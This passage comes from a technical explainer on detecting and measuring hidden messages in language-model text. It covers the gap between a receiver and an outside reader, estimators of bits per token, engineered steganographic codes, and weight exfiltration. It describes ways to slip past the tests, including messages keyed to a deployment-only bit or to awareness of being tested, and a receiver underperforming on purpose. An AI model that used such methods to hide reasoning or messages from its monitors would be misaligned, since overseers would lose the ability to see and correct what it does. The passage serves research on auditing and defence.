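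The trained model predicted about 90% of the decisions correctly. Judging by income and expenses would have given only 70%, so the summaries evidently carried extra information. The original model, which lacked this training, served as the outside reader. It got about 88% right from the summaries and gained slightly more from them than the trained model did. The gap was therefore negative, and by this definition the summaries contained no steganography.

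The summaries did not help either reader name the applicant's nationality. The trained model had learned to adjust its tone to nationality but could not infer nationality from tone when asked.

According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues used the same kind of public code at first, but after much more training it switched to a private one, which did produce a gap. Repeating the measurement during training could reveal such a switch.

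A text with a gap of zero can still be harmful. These summaries conveyed a discriminatory rule, and the outside reader could use it only because the audit task was to predict the decision. A person skimming the summaries for problems might not notice the pattern.

### How the outside reader's training affects the gap

Anwar and colleagues also measured the gap for the six codes they had planted in loan summaries. The receivers scored perfectly on all six, and the outside reader scored 27 to 52 percentage points lower. These six included two codes in the content of the summaries that had largely survived rewording.

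In principle, the method doesn't need clean text, but the outside reader in this experiment was a model trained on 1,500 summaries without a code. Training a reader this way for a real chain of thought would bring back the problem of finding clean examples.

The outside reader also did worse when summaries differed in style from those it was trained on. One code put the headings in upper or lower case, and its summaries were longer and more analytical than the training examples. The outside reader accepted nearly everyone and got only 48% right, 52 points below the reader who knew the code. When it first rewrote each summary in its own style, it got 65% right, so unfamiliar style accounted for about a third of the gap.

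Another of the six codes interpreted the same facts about an applicant favourably or unfavourably. It resembled the tone code that any reader could use, yet it produced a gap of 28 points. The outside reader had probably learned from clean summaries to judge applicants by their finances and pay little attention to tone. This explanation is only a guess, because the models and summaries also differed, but two reasonable choices of outside reader could lead to opposite conclusions about nearly the same code.

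### Weak and strong outside readers

A positive gap can appear without any code if the outside reader is less capable. For example, Gemini and Claude had the same rule for the word-length messages of Tailor and colleagues, so a gap between them would reflect skill rather than knowledge of the code.

In a simple example from Anwar and colleagues, a signal consists of a 0 or 1 plus random noise. One reader answers 1 when the signal is above one half and 0 otherwise, and is right 69% of the time. Another always answers 1 and is right 50% of the time. The gap is 19 percentage points even though nobody has hidden anything.

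A weak reader can also hide a real difference because it has more room to improve. In the ROT-13 experiment on maths problems, Anwar and colleagues tried the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the outside reader. This table shows the results when this model read the text with no words enciphered.

| Reader | Correct without the text | Correct with the text | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver (14 billion parameters) | 32% | 91% | 59 points |
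| Outside reader (3 billion parameters) | 15% | 93% | 78 points |

The gap was −19 points. It was still −5.5 points with a fifth of the words enciphered and −2.5 with a quarter. An investigator using this reader would have seen no sign of a code, although the larger outside reader gave a small positive gap in both cases.

A very strong outside reader may crack the code, which also closes the gap between the two readers. This fits the definition, since the message is no longer hidden from that reader. But the lack of a gap is weak evidence of safety if a weaker model does the monitoring in practice.

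Anwar and colleagues recommend comparing several outside readers of different strengths. If the gap persists with readers at least as capable as the receiver on ordinary text, the outside readers' lack of skill is less likely to explain it. Running the comparison on ordinary texts first helps, because two well-matched readers should show no gap there. Even a persistent gap can't establish intent, because a text might be hard for others to use even if nobody meant to hide anything in it.

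### Messages that the gap misses

Unlike a classifier, the gap can reveal codes that leave a text's statistics unchanged, provided the receiver acts on the hidden message. Anwar and colleagues prove this for the task of distinguishing texts that carry a message from texts that don't, assuming the receiver always distinguishes them correctly. The normalised gap then equals 1 minus the total variation distance between the two kinds of text. That distance is 0 when they are statistically identical and 1 when they never overlap, so a perfectly disguised message gives the maximum gap of 1.

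However, the test works only if the investigator can intercept the text, replay it to both readers, and observe their responses without letting a dangerous action go ahead. The message must also affect those responses during the test. If it matters only next month or in a later conversation, the test will show no gap between the readers' responses.

Anwar and colleagues also prove that a message can depend on something missing from the test. Suppose a model leaves its later self an instruction on whether to sabotage a job, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. It combines this bit with a second bit that will be visible only in real use, writing 0 if the two match and 1 if they differ. If the second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, even the receiver learns nothing from the written bit during the test, so the gap is zero. In real use, the receiver sees the second bit and recovers the instruction.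 The paper suggests that a model's awareness of being tested could be a signal like the second bit.

They also prove that for any finite list of audit tasks, some message will show no gap on any of them. One example is a random number unrelated to the tasks. A message can go undetected this way only if it helps with none of the tasks, so adding tasks reduces the number of messages that can go undetected. For the same reason, a watermark that only identifies the company behind a model produces no gap.

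A receiver might also do badly on purpose. Anwar and colleagues argue that this is harder than in an ordinary test, because ignoring the text completely would look odd, and the receiver doesn't know how well the outside reader will do. But a receiver could ignore only the hidden part and answer from the text's plain meaning, which would probably bring its score close to that of an outside reader who is about equally capable.

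### When the text no longer helps

The text must also help the receiver. Anwar and colleagues chose problems where written reasoning makes a large difference for the fairly small models they tested. Many of these problems would not work for current models, because Schulz and colleagues found that current models can nearly solve the coin-flip type without writing anything. A receiver that gets 98% right without the text can gain at most 2 percentage points from it.

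The normalised gap becomes unreliable when the receiver's gain is this small. Suppose the receiver gains 2 points and the outside reader gains 1, so the normalised gap is 0.5. If each gain has an independent standard error of 1 point, the 1-point difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the true difference could easily be zero.

### Accuracy points and bits

A gap in accuracy doesn't measure how many bits a text hides. One hidden bit that answers a yes-or-no question can raise the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 100%, a gap of 50 points if the outside reader stays at 50%. A 30-bit message containing the same bit and 29 irrelevant ones gives the same gap. Anwar and colleagues consider this an advantage for safety because the measure depends on how useful a message is, not on its length. But it is a drawback when the goal is to measure a channel's capacity.

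Accuracy also ignores confidence. A reader that gives the right answer a probability of 51% every time scores 100%, and so does one that gives it 99%. On a question with two equally likely answers, the text gives the first reader about 0.03 bits of usable information and the second reader about 0.99.

An investigator can measure the gap in bits with the logarithmic loss used by Xu and colleagues. Suppose the receiver is right 95% of the time and always states 95% confidence, while the outside reader is right 60% of the time and always states 60% confidence.

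| | Accuracy gain | Average loss with the text | Gain in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 45 points | 0.29 bits | 0.71 bits |
| Outside reader | 10 points | 0.97 bits | 0.03 bits |
| Gap | 35 points | | 0.68 bits |

The normalised gap is 0.78 in accuracy and 0.96 in bits. The two differ because a reader who is right 60% of the time is 10 points above chance but gets very little information.

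*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that measuring in bits puts different comparisons on a common scale, and that the number of bits a single text provides can be negative. For example, if a reader gives the right answer a probability of 10% after seeing a text, its loss is 3.3 bits, compared with 1 bit for a 50–50 guess, so the text provided −2.3 bits. The investigator therefore has to average over many texts.

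Models may state probabilities in different ways, which led Anwar and colleagues to choose accuracy and is again a problem when the gap is measured in bits. If the outside reader understands the text but is overconfident, its average loss will be too high and the gap will look too large. The investigator can reduce this error by having both readers choose from the same short list of answers and using a separate set of examples to adjust each reader's probabilities.

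The audit task also limits how much hidden information the comparison can measure. If the task has two equally likely answers, the receiver can gain at most 1 bit from each text, even if the text hides a 30-bit password. To measure all 30 bits, the receiver's task must be to recover the password.

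## Estimating bits per token

An investigator calculates bits per token by estimating how many bits a decoder recovers from each text and dividing by the number of tokens. Most mistakes come from estimating the bits, because a decoder that gets 60% of a message's bits right has recovered far less than 60% of the information in the message.

### Why a decoder's score is a lower bound

Let M be a planted message. The sender turns M into a text, a paraphraser may reword the text, and a decoder guesses M from the result. If only the sender sees M, the later steps can't add information about it (the data processing inequality). The guess can't contain more information about M than the text does, so a decoder's score gives a lower bound on how much the text carries.

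For the same reason, rewording cannot increase the total, but it can increase the amount that a particular decoder recovers, as Anwar and colleagues' trained paraphraser did when it translated codewords into plain words. If a decoder recovers more after rewording, the higher figure is also a lower bound for the original text, which must have carried at least as much.

### One bit at a time

Suppose each bit of the message is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the decoder gets a share a of the bits right. Each bit of the message then contributes at least

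1 − H(a), where H(a) = −a log2(a) − (1 − a) log2(1 − a)

This is exact if the decoder's errors are independent and equally common for zeros and ones.

| Accuracy | Bits recovered per message bit |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

If a text of 500 tokens hides 100 bits and a decoder reads them with 60% accuracy, it recovers 100 × 0.029 = 2.9 bits, or about 0.006 bits per token. The decoder gets 60 bits right, but guessing would get 50 right, and nobody can tell which of the 60 are right only by chance. A sender can still use this channel by repeating the message. If all 100 positions hold the same bit, the majority of the decoder's readings will be correct about 98% of the time.

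The 60% should be an average over many texts. In a single text, a guesser's score on 100 bits has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so 60 correct bits could be luck.

Average accuracy can also understate the information recovered when a decoder reads some positions better than others. A decoder that always reads the first 20 bits correctly and guesses the other 80 also scores 60%, but it recovers 20 bits. Schulz and colleagues' Qwen model followed roughly this pattern when it reasoned covertly about five yes-or-no values. The formula gives 0.6 bits for five values at 70% accuracy, but two known values and three guesses, which also average 70%, carry 2 bits. The investigator should therefore apply the formula to each position separately and add up the results.

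Guesses that are right less than 50% of the time also carry information, because a reader can reverse them. GPT-5.4's score of 9% on Holtzman and West's story test comes to 0.56 bits per comparison.

### Whole messages

Some codes deliver the complete message or nothing at all. For these, Roger and Greenblatt used a formula based on f, the share of n-bit messages that the decoder recovers perfectly:

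C = n − f log2(1/f) − (1 − f) log2((2^n − 1)/(1 − f))

The term n is the uncertainty before decoding. The other two terms are the uncertainty left afterwards, assuming that when the decoder is wrong, every other message is equally likely.

Suppose a decoder recovers a 4-bit message perfectly half the time. The second term is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 bits, and the third is 0.5 × log2(30) = 2.45 bits. The text therefore carries 4 − 0.5 − 2.45 = 1.05 bits. Over 250 tokens, that is 0.004 bits per token.

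A decoder that guesses a 4-bit message correctly half the time recovers less than 2 bits per message on average, because the reader doesn't know which guesses are right. If the decoder reported a failure each time instead of guessing wrong, it would recover the full 2 bits. This is another reason to let decoders answer that they found nothing, and to record those answers separately from wrong guesses.

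With long messages, this loss matters less and C is close to f × n. If one in twelve 30-bit messages gets through, f × n is 2.5 bits and the exact formula gives 2.1.

The formula can also serve as a lower bound when the assumption about errors is false. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, derive the same expression in a study of how an attacker could smuggle a model's weights out through its answers. If there are q equally likely messages and the decoder is wrong a share e of the time, the text carries at least

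log2(q) − H(e) − e log2(q − 1)

Errors that favour some wrong messages over others leave less uncertainty, so they can only raise the true figure. The formula reduces to the one for single bits when q = 2. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), one AI agent identified which of four possible secrets another held 98.8% of the time, which is about 1.9 bits per message using the formula with q = 4.

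An accurate estimate requires the correct number of possible messages, q. Tailor and colleagues hid phrases from a list of 412, so q is 412 regardless of how many letters each phrase has.

### Near misses

The all-or-nothing formula can badly underestimate a code that usually gets most of the message through. Suppose a decoder always gets exactly 29 bits of a 30-bit message right, and the wrong bit could be any of the 30. Its output narrows the message to 30 possibilities, so it carries 30 − log2(30), or about 25 bits. But f is zero, so the formula gives almost zero bits.

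Roger and Greenblatt tried two other estimators. One treats each of the n bits as a separate channel and subtracts the uncertainty left in each. They found that this drastically underestimates some codes, and the 30-bit example above shows why. If one message in twelve arrives intact and the rest are random, each bit is right about 54% of the time. Adding up the bits gives 0.15 bits, while the all-or-nothing formula gives 2.1, because the sum ignores that the bits succeed and fail together.

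The other estimator counts how often the output is zero, one, two or more bits away from the message. In the example with one wrong bit, it would give the correct 25 bits. It gave the highest figures of the three, but Roger and Greenblatt attribute this mostly to overfitting, since it has to estimate many frequencies from a few hundred messages.

An investigator can calculate all three estimates, but choosing the largest afterwards would favour whichever one noise had inflated. It's better to choose the estimator on one set of planted messages and report its result on another.

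### Using the decoder's probabilities

A trained decoder usually gives a probability for every possible message. These probabilities contain more than the decoder's best guess, and a formula from Barber and Agakov (2003) makes use of them:

I(M; text) ≥ H(M) − average log loss

Log loss, as in Xu and colleagues' measure of usable information, is −log2 of the probability the decoder gives to the true message. The bound holds because no decoder's average log loss can be lower than the uncertainty about M that remains once the text is known. Subtracting the decoder's average loss from the entropy of M therefore gives a figure that is either exact or too low. *Variational Information Maximization for Feature Selection* (2016) points out that the figure is exact when the decoder's probabilities are the true ones.

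*Improving Mutual Information Estimation with Annealed and Energy-Based Bounds* (2023) explains that when the decoder's probabilities don't match the true ones, the bound falls short by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the decoder's. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are.

If the message is one of 16 and the decoder's average loss is 3.2 bits, each text carries at least 4 − 3.2 = 0.8 bits.

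This method counts partial knowledge. Suppose a decoder always narrows 16 messages down to four equally likely ones. Its best guess is right 25% of the time, and the all-or-nothing formula gives 0.26 bits. The decoder's log loss is 2 bits, so the bound is 4 − 2 = 2 bits, which is the correct figure.

Overconfidence lowers the bound. On a yes-or-no message, a decoder that is right 60% of the time but always assigns its guess a probability of 90% has an average loss of 1.42 bits. The bound is then −0.42 bits, although the decoder's guesses carry 0.03 bits. Mutual information is never negative, so a negative bound means only that the decoder's probabilities are poor and need adjusting.

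The loss must be measured on texts that were not used to train or adjust the decoder. A large enough decoder can memorise its training texts and reach a loss near zero on them, even if the messages were assigned at random. The formula's estimate of the bits recovered from those texts would then be close to the full message length.

### From bits per answer to bits per token

Roger and Greenblatt's main result, measured after rewording, was at most 3 bits per kilobyte. At four characters per token, a kilobyte is about 250 tokens, so this is at most about 0.012 bits per token.

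The answers used to measure entropy averaged 783 bits over 1,274 characters, or about 615 bits per kilobyte. The 3 bits per kilobyte are therefore about 0.5% of the entropy. Answers to the mathematics questions were shorter but had a similar density, averaging 521 bits over 807 characters.

Even at 0.012 bits per token, 100,000 tokens carry 1,200 bits, enough for nine 128-bit encryption keys. This assumes that the sender can maintain the same rate throughout the text. A code that uses only the opening sentence carries 4 bits per answer whether the answer has 250 tokens or 100,000, so the investigator should multiply by the number of answers instead of the number of tokens.

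Answer length also affects the conversion. Average answers in the study ranged from 748 to 1,310 characters, depending on the model and dataset, so 2 bits per answer could mean from 1.5 to 2.7 bits per kilobyte. Four characters per token is a rule of thumb for English and can be far off for code, numbers or other languages, a problem that counting the tokens directly avoids.

The token count should include the whole text. If a 250-token answer carries 4 bits, all in its first 4 tokens, the rate is 1 bit per token for the opening but 0.016 for the whole answer. Both figures are correct, but only the second can be compared with a rate for complete answers.

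### How a useless decoder can seem to work

Another way to estimate mutual information is to make a table with a row for each message and a column for each decoder output, count how often each pair occurs, and treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. With few trials, the estimate is much too high.

Suppose there are 16 messages and a decoder that guesses at random. The table of messages and guesses has 256 cells, so 200 trials give an average of less than one count per cell. Some pairs occur two or three times by chance and others never occur, so the guesses seem to depend on the messages.

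The Miller–Madow correction estimates the size of this error. An entropy calculated from N trials over K possible outcomes is too low by about (K − 1)/(2N ln 2) bits. Mutual information is the entropy of the messages plus the entropy of the outputs, minus the entropy of the pairs. The pairs have the most possible outcomes and therefore the largest error, so the estimate of mutual information is too high by about

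(16 − 1) × (16 − 1) / (2 × 200 × ln 2) = 225 / 277 = 0.81 bits

The correction is to subtract this amount. With 2,000 trials it is 0.08 bits, and with 20,000 it is 0.008.

The correction works best when most cells have several counts. For 200 trials, an exact calculation gives an average estimate of about 0.92 bits for the useless decoder, and 0.1 bits remain after the correction. A common version of the correction counts only the nonempty cells, about 139 of the 256. That version leaves about 0.5 bits, so an investigator using it would still conclude that a useless decoder was reading part of the message.

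A more reliable check is to shuffle the messages among the texts and recalculate the estimate. Shuffling destroys any real link between messages and texts, so any bits that remain are error. The average over many shuffles shows how much a useless decoder would seem to recover from the same number of trials, and the spread shows how large a result chance alone could produce.

The all-or-nothing formula is much less prone to this error because it requires estimating only one number, the share of perfect recoveries. With 16 messages and 200 trials, its estimate for a useless decoder averages only about 0.004 bits. That is a good reason to use it in small experiments, even though it counts near misses as failures.

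### Large values and small samples

Even a perfect correction cannot certify a large amount of information from a small sample without further assumptions. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves this for methods that give a high-confidence lower bound whatever the underlying probabilities are. The bound cannot reliably grow faster than the logarithm of the number of samples. Each additional bit therefore requires multiplying the number of samples by a constant factor, which makes certifying hundreds of bits this way infeasible.

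An investigator can't tell from a small sample whether the sender has a long list of possible messages or a much longer one. Suppose the investigator collects 1,000 texts and decodes a different string from each. The sender might be choosing from 2^128 random keys, which would be 128 bits per text, or from a list of a million strings, which would be about 20 bits. A thousand random choices from a million contain no repeats about 61% of the time, so either case can produce 1,000 different strings.

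Planted messages avoid this limit because the investigator generated them and so knows H(M). As *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) notes, the trained-decoder bound is then practical to estimate. Only the average loss is unknown, and a few hundred texts may be enough to measure it. If the loss has a standard deviation of 1.5 bits across texts, 200 texts give a margin of error of about 0.2 bits.

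A few very large losses can make that average unstable, and a decoder that gives the true message zero probability has an infinite loss. Mixing a 1% uniform guess into the decoder's probabilities prevents this. It raises the loss by at most 0.015 bits on any text and caps it at the message's length in bits plus 6.6.

When the text is a model's own chain of thought, nobody knows how many messages the model could have sent or how likely each one was. An investigator can still measure how much the text reveals about a known fact, such as which of 16 passwords was in the prompt. With 16 passwords, the result can't exceed 4 bits, even if the text also carries other information.

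If a decoder recovers no messages hidden with a particular code, the test still sets an upper limit on how much that decoder can recover from that code. For example, if it recovers none of 200 planted 30-bit messages, its true success rate is probably below 1.5%, which by the all-or-nothing formula means it recovers less than about 0.34 bits per text.

### What engineered codes achieve

Rinberg and colleagues give a short proof that a code which is always decoded correctly can't carry more bits than the entropy of its text. If a text with 600 bits of entropy could carry 700 random bits, one could store those 700 bits in about 600 by compressing the text, which is impossible because random bits can't be compressed. Codes designed by cryptographers show how close a sender can get to this limit.

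In Pang and Bai (2026), in *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding*, the sender and receiver come very close to this ceiling.

The sender and receiver share a secret key and start with a list of about a million possible beginnings of the message. At each position in the text, they use the key to assign every candidate a token drawn at random from the model's next-token probabilities. The sender writes the token assigned to the true message, and the receiver crosses out every candidate with a different token. When the list gets short, both sides replace each remaining candidate with two longer ones, one with a 0 added and one with a 1. A 20-bit check at the end identifies the true message among the remaining candidates.

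Pang and Bai compared this code with seven others on three open models of about 7 billion parameters. The figures below are in bits per token.

| Model | Entropy of ordinary text | Lowest-rate code | Pang and Bai's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.67 |
| Mistral | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Qwen2 | 1.56 | 0.74 | 1.60 |

Their code's rate slightly exceeds the entropy in two rows because the figures come from different samples of text. The code used 98% to 99% of the information in its own text, while the lowest-rate code used 40% to 48%. A trained detector did little better than guessing on the output of either code.

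These rates are roughly 55 to 130 times the 0.012 bits per token that survived rewording in 2023, but they were measured on text that nobody had reworded. The comparison is also weak evidence of what a model could do by itself, because both sides had a key, a program to run the code, and the model's exact probabilities at every token.

The ceilings also vary a lot between models. At four characters per token, Roger and Greenblatt's figure for Llama2-7B-Chat comes to about 2.5 bits per token, four times the figure for Llama3. A rate of 0.012 bits per token is therefore 0.5% of the Llama2 ceiling but 2% of the Llama3 ceiling. An investigator should measure the suspected model's entropy on the same prompts rather than borrow a figure from another study.

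Engineered codes can also fail when the receiver splits the text into different tokens than the sender did. In *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, Yan and Murawaki (2025) describe a sender that writes "no" and "body" as two tokens. The receiver sees only the text, and its software reads "nobody" as one token. The receiver then loses its place in the code and can decode everything that follows incorrectly.

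Such mismatches affected fewer than 1% of tokens, but longer texts are more likely to contain one. Between 34% and 66% of 400-token texts contained at least one, depending on the model. When Yan and Murawaki hid random 128-bit messages, extraction failed about 10% of the time with Llama-2-7b, 5% with the Japanese model Swallow-7b and 7% with Qwen2.5-7b.

If a failed message counts as zero bits, a 10% failure rate lowers the average from 128 bits per message to 115, and a code with a nominal rate of 3 bits per token would deliver about 2.7. The true loss may be smaller, because the receiver can often read the part of a failed message before the tokenization mismatch. Yan and Murawaki eliminated these failures by having both sides exclude any token that the receiver's software would split differently.

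They compared codes at 2 to 6 bits per token, well above the ceilings in the table. Their models were continuing web text, which leaves more freedom than answering a question. Higher rates also made the hidden messages easier to detect. A trained detector identified texts produced with their method with 77% accuracy at 2 to 3 bits per token and 85% at 3 to 4. A rate is therefore hard to interpret without a measure of how ordinary the text still looks.

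### Limiting the rate by replaying the text

A company that runs a model can reduce the maximum number of hidden bits per token by checking how tokens were chosen. Models choose tokens using random numbers generated from a seed. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a trusted server rerun a random sample of answers with the same model and seed. If nobody has interfered, nearly every token should match. Small rounding differences between runs sometimes make a second token plausible, and an attacker can hide information undetected only in those choices.

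At each position, the server works out which tokens it would accept. If it would accept four, the attacker's choice carries at most log2(4) = 2 bits, and if it would accept only one, the choice carries none. Averaging over positions gives an upper bound on bits per token that doesn't depend on the attacker's code. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the bound was less than 0.5% of the maximum possible rate. The paper reports the false alarm rate inconsistently, as below 0.01% in one place and below 0.01, or 1%, in another.

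An attacker who can write any token in the vocabulary can send about 17 bits per token, which is the maximum in this comparison. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) multiplies this maximum by 0.005 to get a bound of about 0.1 bits per token.

Rinberg and colleagues describe this as slowing an attacker down by a factor of more than 200. That figure applies to an attacker who would otherwise write gibberish. An attacker whose text has to look ordinary could send 0.6 to 1.6 bits per token with Pang and Bai's models, so the slowdown for that attacker is only about 6 to 16 times. The comparison is rough because the models and settings differ.

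The bound could be tighter if the receiver doesn't know the seed and the attacker can't search through many possible answers. About 2% of tokens in the experiments had more than one plausible choice. If there are two choices at each of those tokens, the attacker gets about 0.02 bits per token overall. Rinberg and colleagues caution that this estimate is simplified, since an attacker might find prompts with more such tokens.

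A rate of 0.1 bits per token gives less protection when a service produces more text. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that, for a service that sends out roughly a terabyte a day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. Cankaya and colleagues consider the worst case, in which the attacker controls every answer from a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second. At 0.1 bits per token, the attacker could extract 40 megabits per second, enough to copy a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

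Replaying doesn't limit messages that come from the model itself. If a model has learned to encode a number in its choice of words, an untampered rerun with the same seed will produce the same words and the same number. The limit of 0.1 bits per token therefore applies to someone tampering with the server, while a model's own hidden reasoning is still limited by the entropy of its text.

### What to report with a rate

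A figure in bits per token is hard to interpret without the following details:

- How many messages were possible, how likely each one was, and whether the investigator planted them.
- What the decoder knew, including the code, the prompt and the list of possible messages.
- Which formula or estimator produced the figure, and whether it is a lower bound, an upper bound or neither.
- The number of texts, the margin of error, and the result with the messages shuffled.
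- How the investigator counted refusals, empty replies and texts in which the sender failed to encode anything.
- The number of tokens, the software that counted them, and whether the count covers the whole text.
- Whether anyone reworded the text first, and how much the rewording damaged it.
- The entropy of the same model's ordinary text on the same prompts.
- Whether the bits were spread evenly over the answers or came as complete messages in a few of them.
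- The rate for a clean model, which may be well above zero. A clean model's score of 79% on Holtzman and West's story test comes to 0.26 bits per comparison.

The rate also leaves open whether the model uses the bits, which takes a test of its behaviour.

For the 4-bit message that a decoder recovers half the time, an investigator could usefully report planting one of 16 equally likely messages in each of 200 answers of about 250 tokens, and recovering 100 of the messages using a decoder with the code. The all-or-nothing formula gives 1.05 bits per answer, with a 95% range of 0.79 to 1.33, or between 0.003 and 0.005 bits per token.
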